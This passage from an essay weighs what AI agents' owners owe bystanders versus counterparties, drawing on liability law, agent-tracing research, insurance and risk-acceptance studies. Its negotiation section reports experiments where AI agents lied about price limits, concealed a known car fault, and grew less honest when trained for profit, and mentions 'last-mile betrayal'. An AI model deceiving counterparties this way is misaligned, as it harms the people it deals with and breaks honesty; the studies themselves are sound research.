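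Bystanders can sometimes bargain. The neighbours could offer to help pay for the switch. The company needs only $40,000 to make it worth buying, and the neighbours would avoid $90,000 of expected loss, so a deal would leave everyone better off. Ten factory owners on one street might manage this, though it seems unfair that they should have to pay the company not to put their factories at risk. Forty patients could not, because they don't know about each other, the hotel or the agent.

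### A loose drive shaft

Courts have reasoned in a similar way about defective products. In March 1962, Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. Six weeks later, while she was driving it, a driver behind her saw sparks under the car. The Rambler then swerved onto the wrong side of the road and struck Anna May Waters's car. An engineer who examined the Rambler thought its drive shaft, the tube that carries power to the rear wheels, had come loose before the crash. He said only a loose fastening or faulty metal would cause this in a car that had done fewer than 2,800 miles.

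Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer, but the trial judge dismissed the jury before it could decide. The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). The defendants had argued that Waters, who had neither bought nor used the car, could not rely on strict liability, under which a manufacturer or dealer pays for injuries from a defective product even without proof that it was careless. The court replied that this liability comes from tort law, not contract, so it didn't matter that Waters had never dealt with either company. A car with a loose drive shaft is an obvious danger to other people on the road.

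The court added that, if anything, "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user" when injury to them is reasonably foreseeable. Buyers can look for defects and choose a reputable maker and dealer, but bystanders ordinarily can't.

The buyer, Elmore, seems to have had little chance to inspect the car. The dealer had serviced it at about 1,500 miles. Elmore later noticed that it shook at 60 to 65 miles an hour, but her husband could barely feel it and they decided against taking it back. Her choice of manufacturer was probably more useful protection. Similarly, the buyer of an AI agent can't inspect the model to see what it will do, but she can pick a developer with a good record and try the agent on small orders first.

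The remark about greater protection didn't affect the outcome, because Waters got the same right to sue as Elmore. Even equal treatment was fairly new. In 1965 the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, reported no case that had applied strict liability for someone who was not a user or consumer, although courts in Michigan and Connecticut had since done so for bystanders. Later courts adopted the result in *Elmore*, so the argument for protecting bystanders more than buyers mainly helped them get the same protection. An Arizona court, in *Caruth v. Mariani*, called the bystander's need for greater protection one good reason to let bystanders claim too. A California appeal court, in *Shepard v. Superior Court*, cited *Elmore* as the case that extended strict liability to them.

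### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) also gives bystanders the same claim as buyers. An individual harmed by a defective product can seek compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, whether or not she bought or used it. Companies can't claim. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

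A court deciding whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A developer therefore can't assume that it is responsible only for how the agent behaved on the day it was sold.

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It leaves out property that people use only for work, and any data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability under it, though national law may allow claims for them.

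If the hotel were in an EU country, most of the people its agent harmed would get nothing under these rules. The supplier and the clinic are businesses, and a patient who loses a £50 check-up has suffered no injury. A patient whose tumour grew because she missed a scan has been injured, but she would still have to show that the agent's software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Her claim would also be against the software's maker, even though the hotel chose to run it at full speed. She would need another area of law, such as negligence, to claim against the hotel. English negligence law would usually give the other patients nothing either, because they are strangers to the hotel and their loss is purely financial.

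### Whether anyone tells the bystander

A right to compensation is useful only to someone who knows that an agent harmed her. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, published in August 2026, found little public evidence that she would know. Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo collected 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One person recorded whether each document clearly described certain functions, including activity logs, approval before an important step, and a way to challenge what an agent had done.

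Of the documents, 37 clearly described logs or similar records, and 30 clearly described effects on third parties. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair what an agent had done to the outside world. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed, and that document was about designing AI systems in general, not about running agents. Another 28 partly described this. For example, a document might mention feedback without specifying who would review it.

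Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail about how the agents ran, which should have made safeguards easier to find. But the figures describe the documents, not the systems. A paper that introduces a test for coding agents is unlikely to describe a complaints desk, and companies may have procedures that they don't publish. The other 17 sources provide a partial check. Nine clearly described logs, one a way to challenge an action, and none a way to repair it. No second person checked the coding of the documents, so the exact counts are less reliable than the large gap between logs and remedies.

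In Shi and DiFranzo's airline example, an agent changes a booking for one customer, and the change affects someone travelling with him. The airline may have a perfect record of every step, but the companion can't see it and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier and telling the people affected who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to have it corrected.

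This would work well for the companion, whose name is in the booking, but much less well for the clinic's patients. The hotel agent's log would list thousands of requests for towel prices but no appointments. To notify the patients, someone would first have to discover that the catalogue and the booking page shared a server.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Even a bystander who knows that an agent harmed her has to find out whose agent it was. Chocron and colleagues propose connecting the traffic that the clinic can see with the account records of the company that hosts the agent's model. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive piece of text, such as an invented reference code in a support message, where the agent will read it. The body then asks the model's host to search its logs for that text within a short period. If the text turns up in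 one customer's session, the host has found the account.

A malicious owner could filter out odd codes before they reached the model. The researchers therefore also use features that the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page, so an owner who removes them makes the agent worse at its job. In their tests, the simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and the subtler signals still worked when someone tried to disguise them.

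The method can't trace an agent whose model runs on its owner's own computers, because no outside company has the logs. It also works only if the agent is still reading something the authorised body can change. The hotel's agent never reads the clinic's booking page, so the code would have to go into the linen catalogue, and the clinic would need the supplier's help. Even then, the trace would fail if the agent had written a simple program to collect the prices and never passed those pages to the model.

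Investigators can already trace individual cases through company records and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this but say the problem is the number of cases, and nobody will get a court order over a £50 appointment.

Finding the account may not settle who is legally responsible, either. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is responsible for what it did there. They propose their own design for a public register that ties each agent to a legal person. It would help least with agents whose owners have the most reason not to register them.

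Poor tracing weakens the incentive to take care even when the owner is rich. Suppose an agent creates the same 1% chance of a $10 million loss as the one in the warehouse, but its owner could pay the whole sum. If victims always found the owner, the owner would expect to pay $100,000 and would buy the $50,000 precaution. If they found the owner one time in five, the owner would expect to pay $20,000 and wouldn't buy it. The precaution is worth buying for the owner only if victims have at least an even chance of finding out whom to sue.

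### Could liability, insurance or regulation close the gap?

One could object that if the problem is that companies can't pay or victims can't find them, the law can fix this directly without giving bystanders a special moral status.

If shareholders also had to pay, the company in the warehouse example would buy the switch once it and its owners had more than $5 million between them. Hansmann and Kraakman answer the worry that shareholder liability would frighten off investors by pointing to California, which made shareholders liable for company debts from 1849 to 1931 without evident harm to its economy. They admit that some owners would try to escape liability, for instance by selling each oil tanker to a different person with few assets. Someone who sets up an AI agent on a rented server may have few assets to begin with.

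Another reform would pay accident victims before secured lenders. Victims often recover a smaller share of what a bankrupt company owes them than its secured creditors do (Sperduto, 2021, *Three and a Half Rules for Tort Claims*). Countries differ in how they rank claims, including damages for torts, and *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (2026) compares their laws. In the United States, many scholars support putting victims first, but *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* notes that Congress has not acted. In the warehouse example, the reform would stop the bank from taking $600,000 ahead of the neighbours. It wouldn't create any more money, so the company would still expect to lose $10,000 at most and would still leave out the switch. The bank might then insist on a switch to protect its loan, which would help the neighbours more than being paid first.

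Compulsory insurance looks more promising, because an insurer can do the bargaining that the neighbours can't. If the company had to insure against the full $10 million, the insurer would expect to pay $100,000 without the switch and nothing with it. If the insurer inspected the warehouse and set the premium accordingly, the company would buy the switch. With only $2 million of cover, the insurer's expected cost is $20,000. The company also risks its own $1 million if the damage exceeds the cover, which adds $10,000. The total of $30,000 is still less than the price of the switch. The company would buy the switch only if the required cover exceeded $4 million.

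Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that regulators could set such figures well, because the right amount differs between industries and changes with technology. They mention New York taxi companies that carried the legal minimum of insurance, which was typically a small fraction of the loss from a serious accident. An AI agent is even harder to insure in this way, because the same software might order towels for one customer and control a warehouse's heating for another.

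How often victims go unpaid is also uncertain. Bebchuk and Fried concede that uninsured accident claims don't often appear in bankruptcies, although they can be very large when they do. In two of 43 large company reorganisations that other researchers studied, tort claims made up more than two-thirds of the unsecured debt. The shortfall in compensation may therefore be small for ordinary accidents but large for rare disasters.

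A regulator could instead require the switch. This works even if the company is poor and hard to trace, as long as inspectors visit. But the regulator has to know in advance about the danger and how to prevent it. For warehouses it probably does. For the hotel's agent, it would have to foresee that a purchasing tool could stop patients from confirming appointments, or set a general limit on automated queries. American law on hazardous waste combined several of these methods. A 1976 statute required disposal firms to have minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 statute extended liability to the owners and operators of waste sites, which courts sometimes took to include parent companies, lenders and customers. Hansmann and Kraakman consider the combination effective.

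The objection is largely right about this argument. If insurance, liability and inspection together made every company take proper care, bystanders' inability to bargain would give no further reason to treat them differently. Any remaining reason would have to come from another argument, such as the consent argument, which applies even to a bystander who is certain to be compensated. In the meantime, the remedies themselves often have to single out people who can't bargain. Hansmann and Kraakman's reform does so explicitly by removing limited liability for claims by accident victims and keeping it for claims by informed lenders.

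The argument also applies to a group slightly different from bystanders. It covers a supplier that knows nothing about the agent's queries, even though the supplier is a counterparty. It applies much less strongly to the company that rents out the shared server. That company is as much a bystander as the patients are, because it has no dealings with the hotel, but it can see the traffic and cut it off within minutes.

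## What an AI system owes the people it deals with

The hotel's agent could wrong the linen supplier in ways it could never wrong the clinic's patients, because it never speaks to them. It could lie to the supplier about the size of an order, go back on an agreed price, or let the supplier spend money on a deal the hotel is about to cancel.

One argument against putting bystanders first is that dealing with someone creates duties that nobody owes to a stranger. Investing in a relationship also makes a person easier to hurt, and a loss hurts just as much however the person came to be exposed to it. Software can't have legal duties, so any duties fall on the hotel and the companies that built its agent.

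### Duties that begin with dealing

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly said he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline told a Canadian tribunal it couldn't be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". In 2024 the tribunal rejected that defence and awarded Moffatt about C$650. It treated the chatbot as just part of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt*. Moffatt won because he was a customer who had reasonably relied on information on that website, so someone who had never dealt with the airline would have had no such claim.

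Agency law protects reliance in a similar way, through apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent can commit its principal to a deal if the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose the hotel's manager privately limits the agent to orders of up to £5,000, but the hotel says on its website that the agent "handles all our purchasing". The agent then orders £8,000 of towels. If the same rule applies to software, the hotel has to pay for all of them, because its website gave the supplier reason to think the order was authorised.

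The result changes if only the agent said that it could spend £8,000. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, states that this kind of authority can never arise from the agent's acts alone. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that human agents implicitly guarantee their own authority, so a third party who loses money because an agent exceeded that authority can sue the agent. Nobody can collect damages from software, so the supplier loses this protection unless a court holds the hotel or a developer liable on the guarantee.

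*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes, as a technical substitute, a credential that lets other parties confirm automatically that an agent is acting for its principal and within its authority. The supplier's computer could then read the £5,000 limit before accepting the order.

How far agency law applies to AI agents is still uncertain. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, holds that a computer program cannot be an agent. Other laws can lead to much the same result as agency law. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a federal law from 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Courts still have to decide when a program's action is attributable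 to that person.

Businesses differ in how they handle AI mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes an owner who refunded a deposit and cancelled the order because the AI-generated code behind it wasn't valid.

The patients could not use any of these rules, because they did not rely on anything the hotel or its agent said. They have to depend on the general law about injuring other people, which covers anyone. A California law from 2025, for example, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that other defences remain, including that the harm was unforeseeable.

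The AI system owes the supplier some extra duties, but they are fairly modest. A human purchasing agent owes loyalty to the hotel, not to the supplier, and may bargain as hard as the law allows. English law recognises no general duty to negotiate in good faith. Under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, a negotiator's statements about what price she would take are ordinarily not statements of material fact. So the hotel may keep quiet about the most it would pay for towels, but it may not invent a rival bid or claim to need 4,000 towels when it needs 400.

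Honesty may also include revealing who is behind an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody buys the booking, the restaurant has an empty table and no customer to charge. The paper recommends that developers train agents to disclose whom they represent, and observes that current honesty training doesn't include this.

### How AI agents treat the other side

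A hotel can promise its suppliers fair dealing and then use an AI agent that treats them unfairly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a gap between specification and execution, because the promise holds only if the agent interprets it properly while negotiating. Several experiments have measured how AI agents behave during negotiations.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), AI buyers and sellers haggled over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice and a can of tuna. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum. In some trials both sides knew both limits, and in others one or both knew only their own. They made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds, and if the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers. Each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba played against itself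 in 320 trials.

Another AI model then rated how honest the agents had been about their own limits. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant helping the other side even to its own disadvantage. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role, which is below the 2 it would have scored for keeping its limit to itself. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller twice misrepresented its costs, once by naming a minimum price about $1 above the real one.

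Misleading the other side brought no advantage. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers still got 70% of the available gain and the sellers got 29%, the opposite of what game theory predicts. The researchers think this happened because the uninformed side opened with an ambitious offer and the informed side gradually moved towards it.

This changed when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to make money. It was rewarded only for its share of the gain, not for deceiving anyone. Trained buyers and sellers both got better prices, but their honesty scores fell, by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. In one version, the trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyers' maximum, so the buyers lost money by trading.

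Bluffing about one's lowest price is a mild offence that human negotiators commit constantly. Hiding a fault in the goods is more serious. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), AI sellers knew of a transmission fault, and every seller model hid it when revealing it threatened the sale. An automated monitor flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on which models were paired. One negotiation could contain several deceptions, so these figures don't show what share of negotiations were honest. The worst seller was a small model, but deception didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

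In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found large differences in how often AI models lie when negotiating. They set 13 models against one another in exercises adapted from business-school courses. AI judges, checked against human annotators, gave Grok-4 a lie rate of about 11%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 32% and Gemini 3 Pro 40%. Most models lied more when price was the only issue; Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 50% in those negotiations and 23% in negotiations over several issues. The researchers think this is because claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Agents that lied more than their opponents also took slightly more of the gain, about 1.9 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation.

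The same study tested GPT-5 against business students who had taken a negotiation course. In 68 sessions about the sale of a property, with the students as sellers, GPT-5 took 60% of the gain on average. In 40 sessions about a job offer, where the two sides could trade one term against another, the students took 54%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A counterparty who can always walk away may still do badly if she stays.

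These experiments give good reason to enforce honesty towards counterparties. They are weaker evidence about real markets, because the negotiations were simulated and AI judges scored much of the behaviour. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, the judge was GPT-5.2, one of the five models under test. The experiments also don't support ranking counterparties above bystanders, because none of them included anyone outside the deal whom an agent could have harmed.

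### A machine that suits one customer

Suppose the agent offers the supplier £10 each for 4,000 towels with the hotel's crest woven in. To make them, the supplier has to buy a £12,000 loom attachment with no other use and no resale value. Cotton and labour cost £6 a towel. At that price, the supplier earns £16,000 above those running costs, enough to pay for the attachment and leave £4,000 in profit.

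Once the supplier has bought the attachment, the agent writes again and offers £7. The supplier accepts, because the sale earns it £4,000 above its running costs and reduces its loss from £12,000 to £8,000. Accepting any price above £6 would have been better than refusing.

Economists call this hold-up. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson made it central to his account of why firms exist. Before the investment, the supplier can choose among many customers and the hotel among many suppliers. Afterwards, the supplier's equipment is worth much more with this hotel than with any other customer. Williamson called that change the "fundamental transformation". Hold-up can hurt the hotel too, because a supplier that expects it won't buy the attachment, and the hotel won't get its towels.

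The usual safeguards are a long-term contract, a deposit or a buyer who pays for the special equipment. A binding contract at £10 would make the second offer a breach, but a small firm may hesitate to sue, and it may have bought the attachment before anyone signed, relying on friendly messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar tactic, "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. An agent told to cut costs might do this even if nobody at the hotel wanted it to. Neither side in the negotiation experiments had to invest before bargaining, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen.

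Margaret Blair applied the same reasoning to employees in *Ownership and Control* (1995). Workers who learn skills useful only to their current employer have made an investment they can't take elsewhere, so they share the firm's risks much as shareholders do. If the receptionist loses her job because an AI agent takes over the hotel's bookings, what she learned about the hotel's system is worthless when she looks for another. Blair thought corporate governance should protect such investments.

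The argument for favouring people who invest is that the hotel encouraged them to make themselves vulnerable to it. It asked for the crest, so it can't treat the supplier as a stranger who happened to buy a loom attachment. This seems right but incomplete, because the supplier could have asked for a deposit or a higher price before it invested, while the patients had no such opportunity.

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers a more general basis for duties to people who depend on us. Goodin argues that we have special duties to our friends, clients and business partners because they are particularly vulnerable to what we do, and not, as most people suppose, because we took those duties on. On his view, a promise matters largely because someone has come to rely on it.

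On Goodin's view, the hotel has a strong duty to a supplier who has spent £12,000 on its crest. But it gives no general priority to people who made deals, because someone can be vulnerable to a person she has never met. On the evening the agent runs, a patient who needs to confirm a scan depends on the hotel's choice of speed as much as the supplier depends on its choice of price. How much the hotel owes each of them would depend on what they stand to lose and whether anyone else could protect them. A patient with a suspected tumour could come before a supplier with plenty of other customers, but the order could reverse if the supplier faced bankruptcy and the patient only had a routine check-up.

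Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets a stricter condition for the strongest duties. He argues that developers can owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour to people who use an AI assistant for months, because those users come to rely on choices that the developer controls. As well as control and vulnerability, he requires the developer to have undertaken, at least by implication, to act in the user's interest, as it does when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned. The hotel's agent gives the supplier no such assurance. Any sensible supplier knows that the agent's job is to get cheap towels, so it can expect honest terms but not an agent that looks after its interests.

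### Two people and one broken wrist

The simplest objection to putting bystanders first is that equal harms deserve equal weight. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that from the point of view of the universe one person's good matters no more than another's. Someone who takes this view has no reason to care how a victim came to be exposed, except where it affects how much she suffers. For example, a supplier who expects trouble can keep cash in reserve, so an unexpected loss of £50 may hurt a patient who is a bystander more than it hurts the supplier. On this view, the patient would then deserve more protection only because her harm is greater.

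The usual reply is that consent changes who is wronged but not how much a harm hurts. Suppose the hotel is testing a self-driving luggage trolley in its car park when the brakes fail. Two people are in its path: an engineer who understood the danger and freely agreed to take part in the test, and a woman walking to a bus stop. The trolley would break the wrist of whichever person it hit. The manager can steer it by remote control, but away from only one of them.

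A wrist injury would be equally bad for either woman, so a strict believer in equal weight would toss a coin. Most people would probably steer the trolley towards the engineer. She agreed to that risk, but the hotel had no permission to use the other woman in its test, so it would also wrong her if the trolley hit her. The manager can therefore accept that the injuries are equally bad and still have a reason to choose between them.

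That reason has limits. If the engineer would lose her hand and the passer-by would get a bruise, the manager should steer towards the passer-by. Consent also stops mattering once the accident is over. Suppose the trolley hits both women and the ambulance has one dose of strong painkiller. The engineer agreed to the risk of being hit, but not to waiting longer for treatment, so her consent gives the paramedic no reason to treat the passer-by first.

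In the hotel case, the agent's queries slow both the supplier's catalogue and the clinic's booking page, and neither the supplier nor the patients agreed to that risk. If a technician can restore only one site tonight, consent gives her no reason to favour the patients. She should probably still restore the clinic's page, because a missed scan is usually worse than a lost towel order.

### Different duties to the supplier and the patients

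The hotel owes the supplier truthful terms, and it owes the patients a booking page that works as well, as far as any of them could notice, as it would have without the agent. A duty to avoid all disruption would be too strict, since every query uses a little of the server's capacity and even one would be forbidden.

The supplier is also entitled to a working website, unless it has agreed to extra traffic. Dealing with the hotel therefore adds some duties and may remove others.

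| | Linen supplier | Clinic's patients |
|---|---|---|
| What the hotel owes | True statements, the agreed price and no disruption beyond what the supplier accepted | No noticeable disruption |
| When the duty begins | For honesty, when the agent first makes contact; for the price, when they agree on it | Before the agent starts running |
| Who can waive it | The supplier, usually with one signature | Each patient, for herself only |
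| Usual remedy in English law | Damages for breach of contract, which can include lost profit | Usually nothing for a purely financial loss |

Whether the supplier or the patients have the stronger protection depends on what "stronger" means. The supplier can recover more money if things go wrong, but the patients' protection is harder to bargain away, because the hotel would need forty separate agreements. Honesty and freedom from disruption are also hard to compare directly, since a true statement about towels doesn't help a patient.

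The comparison matters most when the hotel can't meet both duties. Suppose the agent has promised the supplier a final order by six o'clock and can finish in time only by running at full speed while the patients are trying to confirm their appointments. The supplier loses £300 if the order is late, and the patients' expected loss is £200 if the agent runs at full speed. Keeping the promise would give the smaller expected loss, but the hotel made that promise, so it can send the order late and pay the supplier £300 itself. It has no right to keep its word by using up a service that the patients need.

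Now suppose that a late order would ruin £40,000 of dyed cloth and bankrupt the supplier, which the hotel can't afford to compensate. Suppose also that all forty appointments are routine check-ups that the clinic can rebook. It then seems better to run the agent at full speed and pay the patients for their trouble. A rule that always put bystanders first would require the hotel to let the cloth spoil.

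## Evidence and rules that hold involuntary risk to a stricter limit

Safety regulators set stricter limits for the public than for workers long before companies had AI agents. Researchers have also tried to measure how much more risk people will accept by choice than when others impose it. The best-known estimate, about a thousand times more, is based on very little data.

### Starr's factor of a thousand

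The estimate comes from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that societies find by trial and error an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so past accident records would show what people accept. This method is called revealed preference.

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. He measured the benefit of voluntary activities, such as hunting, skiing and smoking, by the money an average participant spent on them, and the benefit of involuntary ones by what they added to an average person's annual income. For both kinds of activity, the risk people accepted rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. At the same level of benefit, they accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from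 involuntary ones.

Starr attached caveats to his figures, including that authorities or dogma can influence how much involuntary risk a public accepts. Other writers often cited the figures without enough of these caveats, which worried Otway and Cohen (1975). In *Revealed Preferences*, they fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3 as Starr had reported. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had placed the natural hazards point arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. The other three points gave a power of about 6.

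If both curves follow a cube law, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is the same at every level of benefit. With powers of 1.8 and 6, the ratio shrinks as the benefit grows, in proportion to 1/*B*^4.2, where *B* is the benefit. Doubling the benefit divides the ratio by about 18. If people accepted 1,000 times more voluntary than involuntary risk at one level of benefit, they would accept equal amounts of both at about five times that benefit, and less voluntary than involuntary risk beyond it. The refitted curves cross, and Otway and Cohen call any numerical ratio based on them speculative.

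Three data points can't support a sixth-power relationship, and moving any of them changes the result, so Otway and Cohen didn't present it as a discovery. The points also depend on how the benefit is estimated. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how far national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen started from the output of the utility companies and got about $100 at most.

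Starr's classification of activities is also doubtful. He counted driving and airline travel as involuntary, though most people have some choice about both. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber asked Americans to rate activities from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Motor vehicles averaged 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint. Without those two, electric power would be the only usable point on Starr's involuntary curve.

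The money people spend on an activity is also a poor measure of its benefit. An archival *Note on Starr's analysis* points out that some activities have a "thrill" value linked to the risk itself. If a climber chooses a route partly because it is dangerous, we can infer little from her choice about the risk she would accept from an electricity company.

Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in which risks people accept. This is a much weaker claim than a thousandfold difference, and no regulator could derive a limit from it.

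### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a survey of 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, who judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits and others the risk of death. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. They also rated nine characteristics of each risk, including how voluntary, controllable and dreaded it was.

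In half of their judgments, they said an activity should be safer. They would accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had supposed. But voluntariness had almost no correlation with how risky an activity seemed (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Dread and the severity of an accident mattered far more. The nine characteristics also tended to cluster in two groups, one mainly about new and poorly understood risks and the other about severe ones. Voluntariness belonged to the first group, so a study that looks only at whether people chose a risk may pick up the effect of unfamiliarity.

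Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The ranking of the activities by risk had barely changed, but this time voluntariness mattered. With all nine characteristics in the analysis, each extra point towards "involuntary" went with a perceived risk 10.2 points higher, on a scale where the least risky activity scored 10 and handguns, the highest-rated, averaged 77. Each extra point also went with a perceived benefit 15.6 points higher, perhaps because societies impose risky technologies on people mainly when the benefits are large.

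Voluntariness had also moved closer to dread, and now belonged about equally to the group of characteristics concerned with unknown risks and the group concerned with dread, catastrophe and lack of control. Involuntary risks were usually uncontrollable too (a correlation of 0.8), and 30 activities are too few to separate the two effects reliably. The combined analysis suggests this was a problem, because people saw more controllable activities as riskier, the opposite of what most theories of risk perception would predict.

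A risk can seem large and still be acceptable. The participants ranked handguns as the riskiest item on the list but, on average, considered their current level of risk about right. They rated skiing the most voluntary activity, yet those who had judged risks wanted it to be twelve times safer. The same people would have let pesticides, the most involuntary item after nuclear power, become somewhat riskier. That group had only 33 people, so the answers about single activities may be due to chance, but they are the opposite of what Starr's theory predicts. Although the survey is decent evidence that involuntary risks look bigger to people, it is therefore poor evidence that people want a lower limit for them.

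For AI, even that much is hard to establish. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans about failures of an imaginary chatbot. It examined which failures people knew about, which risks they connected with them and who they thought should deal with them. The answers don't establish whether people had chosen the risk. Participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that come from a developer's earlier choices, such as how it collects data.

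That finding complicates surveys of attitudes to involuntary AI risk. A chatbot user sees its false answers, but someone whose writing or medical record went into the training data sees no sign of the risk. If people overlook risks they never chose, a survey will find that they worry less about those risks, even if they don't accept them.

### From a preference to a rule

Even if a better survey found that most people wanted bystanders to face a tenth of the risk that users face, a regulator would still need a reason to act on that preference. In *Risk within Reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that society overreacts to some risks, such as trace chemicals that might cause cancer, and does too little to reduce voluntary ones, such as those from cars and diet. A regulator that follows public concern alone could save fewer lives for the same money.

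The ratio is most dangerous when someone treats it as an exchange rate between lives. A regulator who used Starr's factor this way would save one bystander rather than 999 skiers, which almost nobody would defend. A stricter limit on involuntary risk only restricts the chance of harm that an organisation may create for any one person without asking her. It doesn't justify letting the skiers die or withdrawing their mountain rescue service.

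It also matters why people hold the preference. If they fear a technology because they think it kills thousands of people a year, when it kills three, their fear should carry less weight once they know the facts. A patient who objects that the hotel gambled with her appointment without asking her isn't mistaken about the odds, so learning that they were one in ten won't answer her objection. A survey can show that many people share the objection, but it would be just as good if few did. Most people might also prefer cheap hotel rooms to protecting forty strangers' appointments, and going by the majority would then favour the hotel.

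### Workers and neighbours

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE published the first version in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station.

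HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other industries. It sets the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk at a one-in-1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE considers a risk below about one in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. The tenfold gap therefore applies only to serious risks, where the consent argument is also strongest.

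These boundaries are not targets. An employer whose risks fall in the tolerable region must still reduce them until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The average British worker's risk of a fatal accident is well below one in 100,000 a year. Companies nevertheless widely use HSE's figures to set their own criteria. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise this practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

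Workers accept their jobs and neighbours don't accept the factory, but differences other than consent could also explain the tenfold gap between their limits. Workers are adults, usually healthy ones, while the neighbours include babies and people too ill to leave the house. An employer can train its staff and watch for early signs of harm. Workers also spend less time at risk. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year at the workers' limit runs about 49 times as much risk per hour as a neighbour who is always at home and exposed at the neighbours' limit. The gap is tenfold or 49-fold depending on the unit, which is another reason to distrust comparisons with Starr's figure, which is per hour.

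A regulator that cared only about total deaths, and not about consent, could also have good reason to set a lower limit for a plant's neighbours than for its workers, because the neighbours can be far more numerous. A plant with 200 workers and 20,000 neighbours, all at their respective limits, would cause an expected 0.2 deaths a year among the workers and two among the neighbours, even with the neighbours' lower limit.

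Pay explains less than it seems to. Otway and Cohen found that job hazards accounted for at most 10% of wages in American pay scales, and that small coal mines generally paid less than large ones even though they had more accidents.

### Radiation doses

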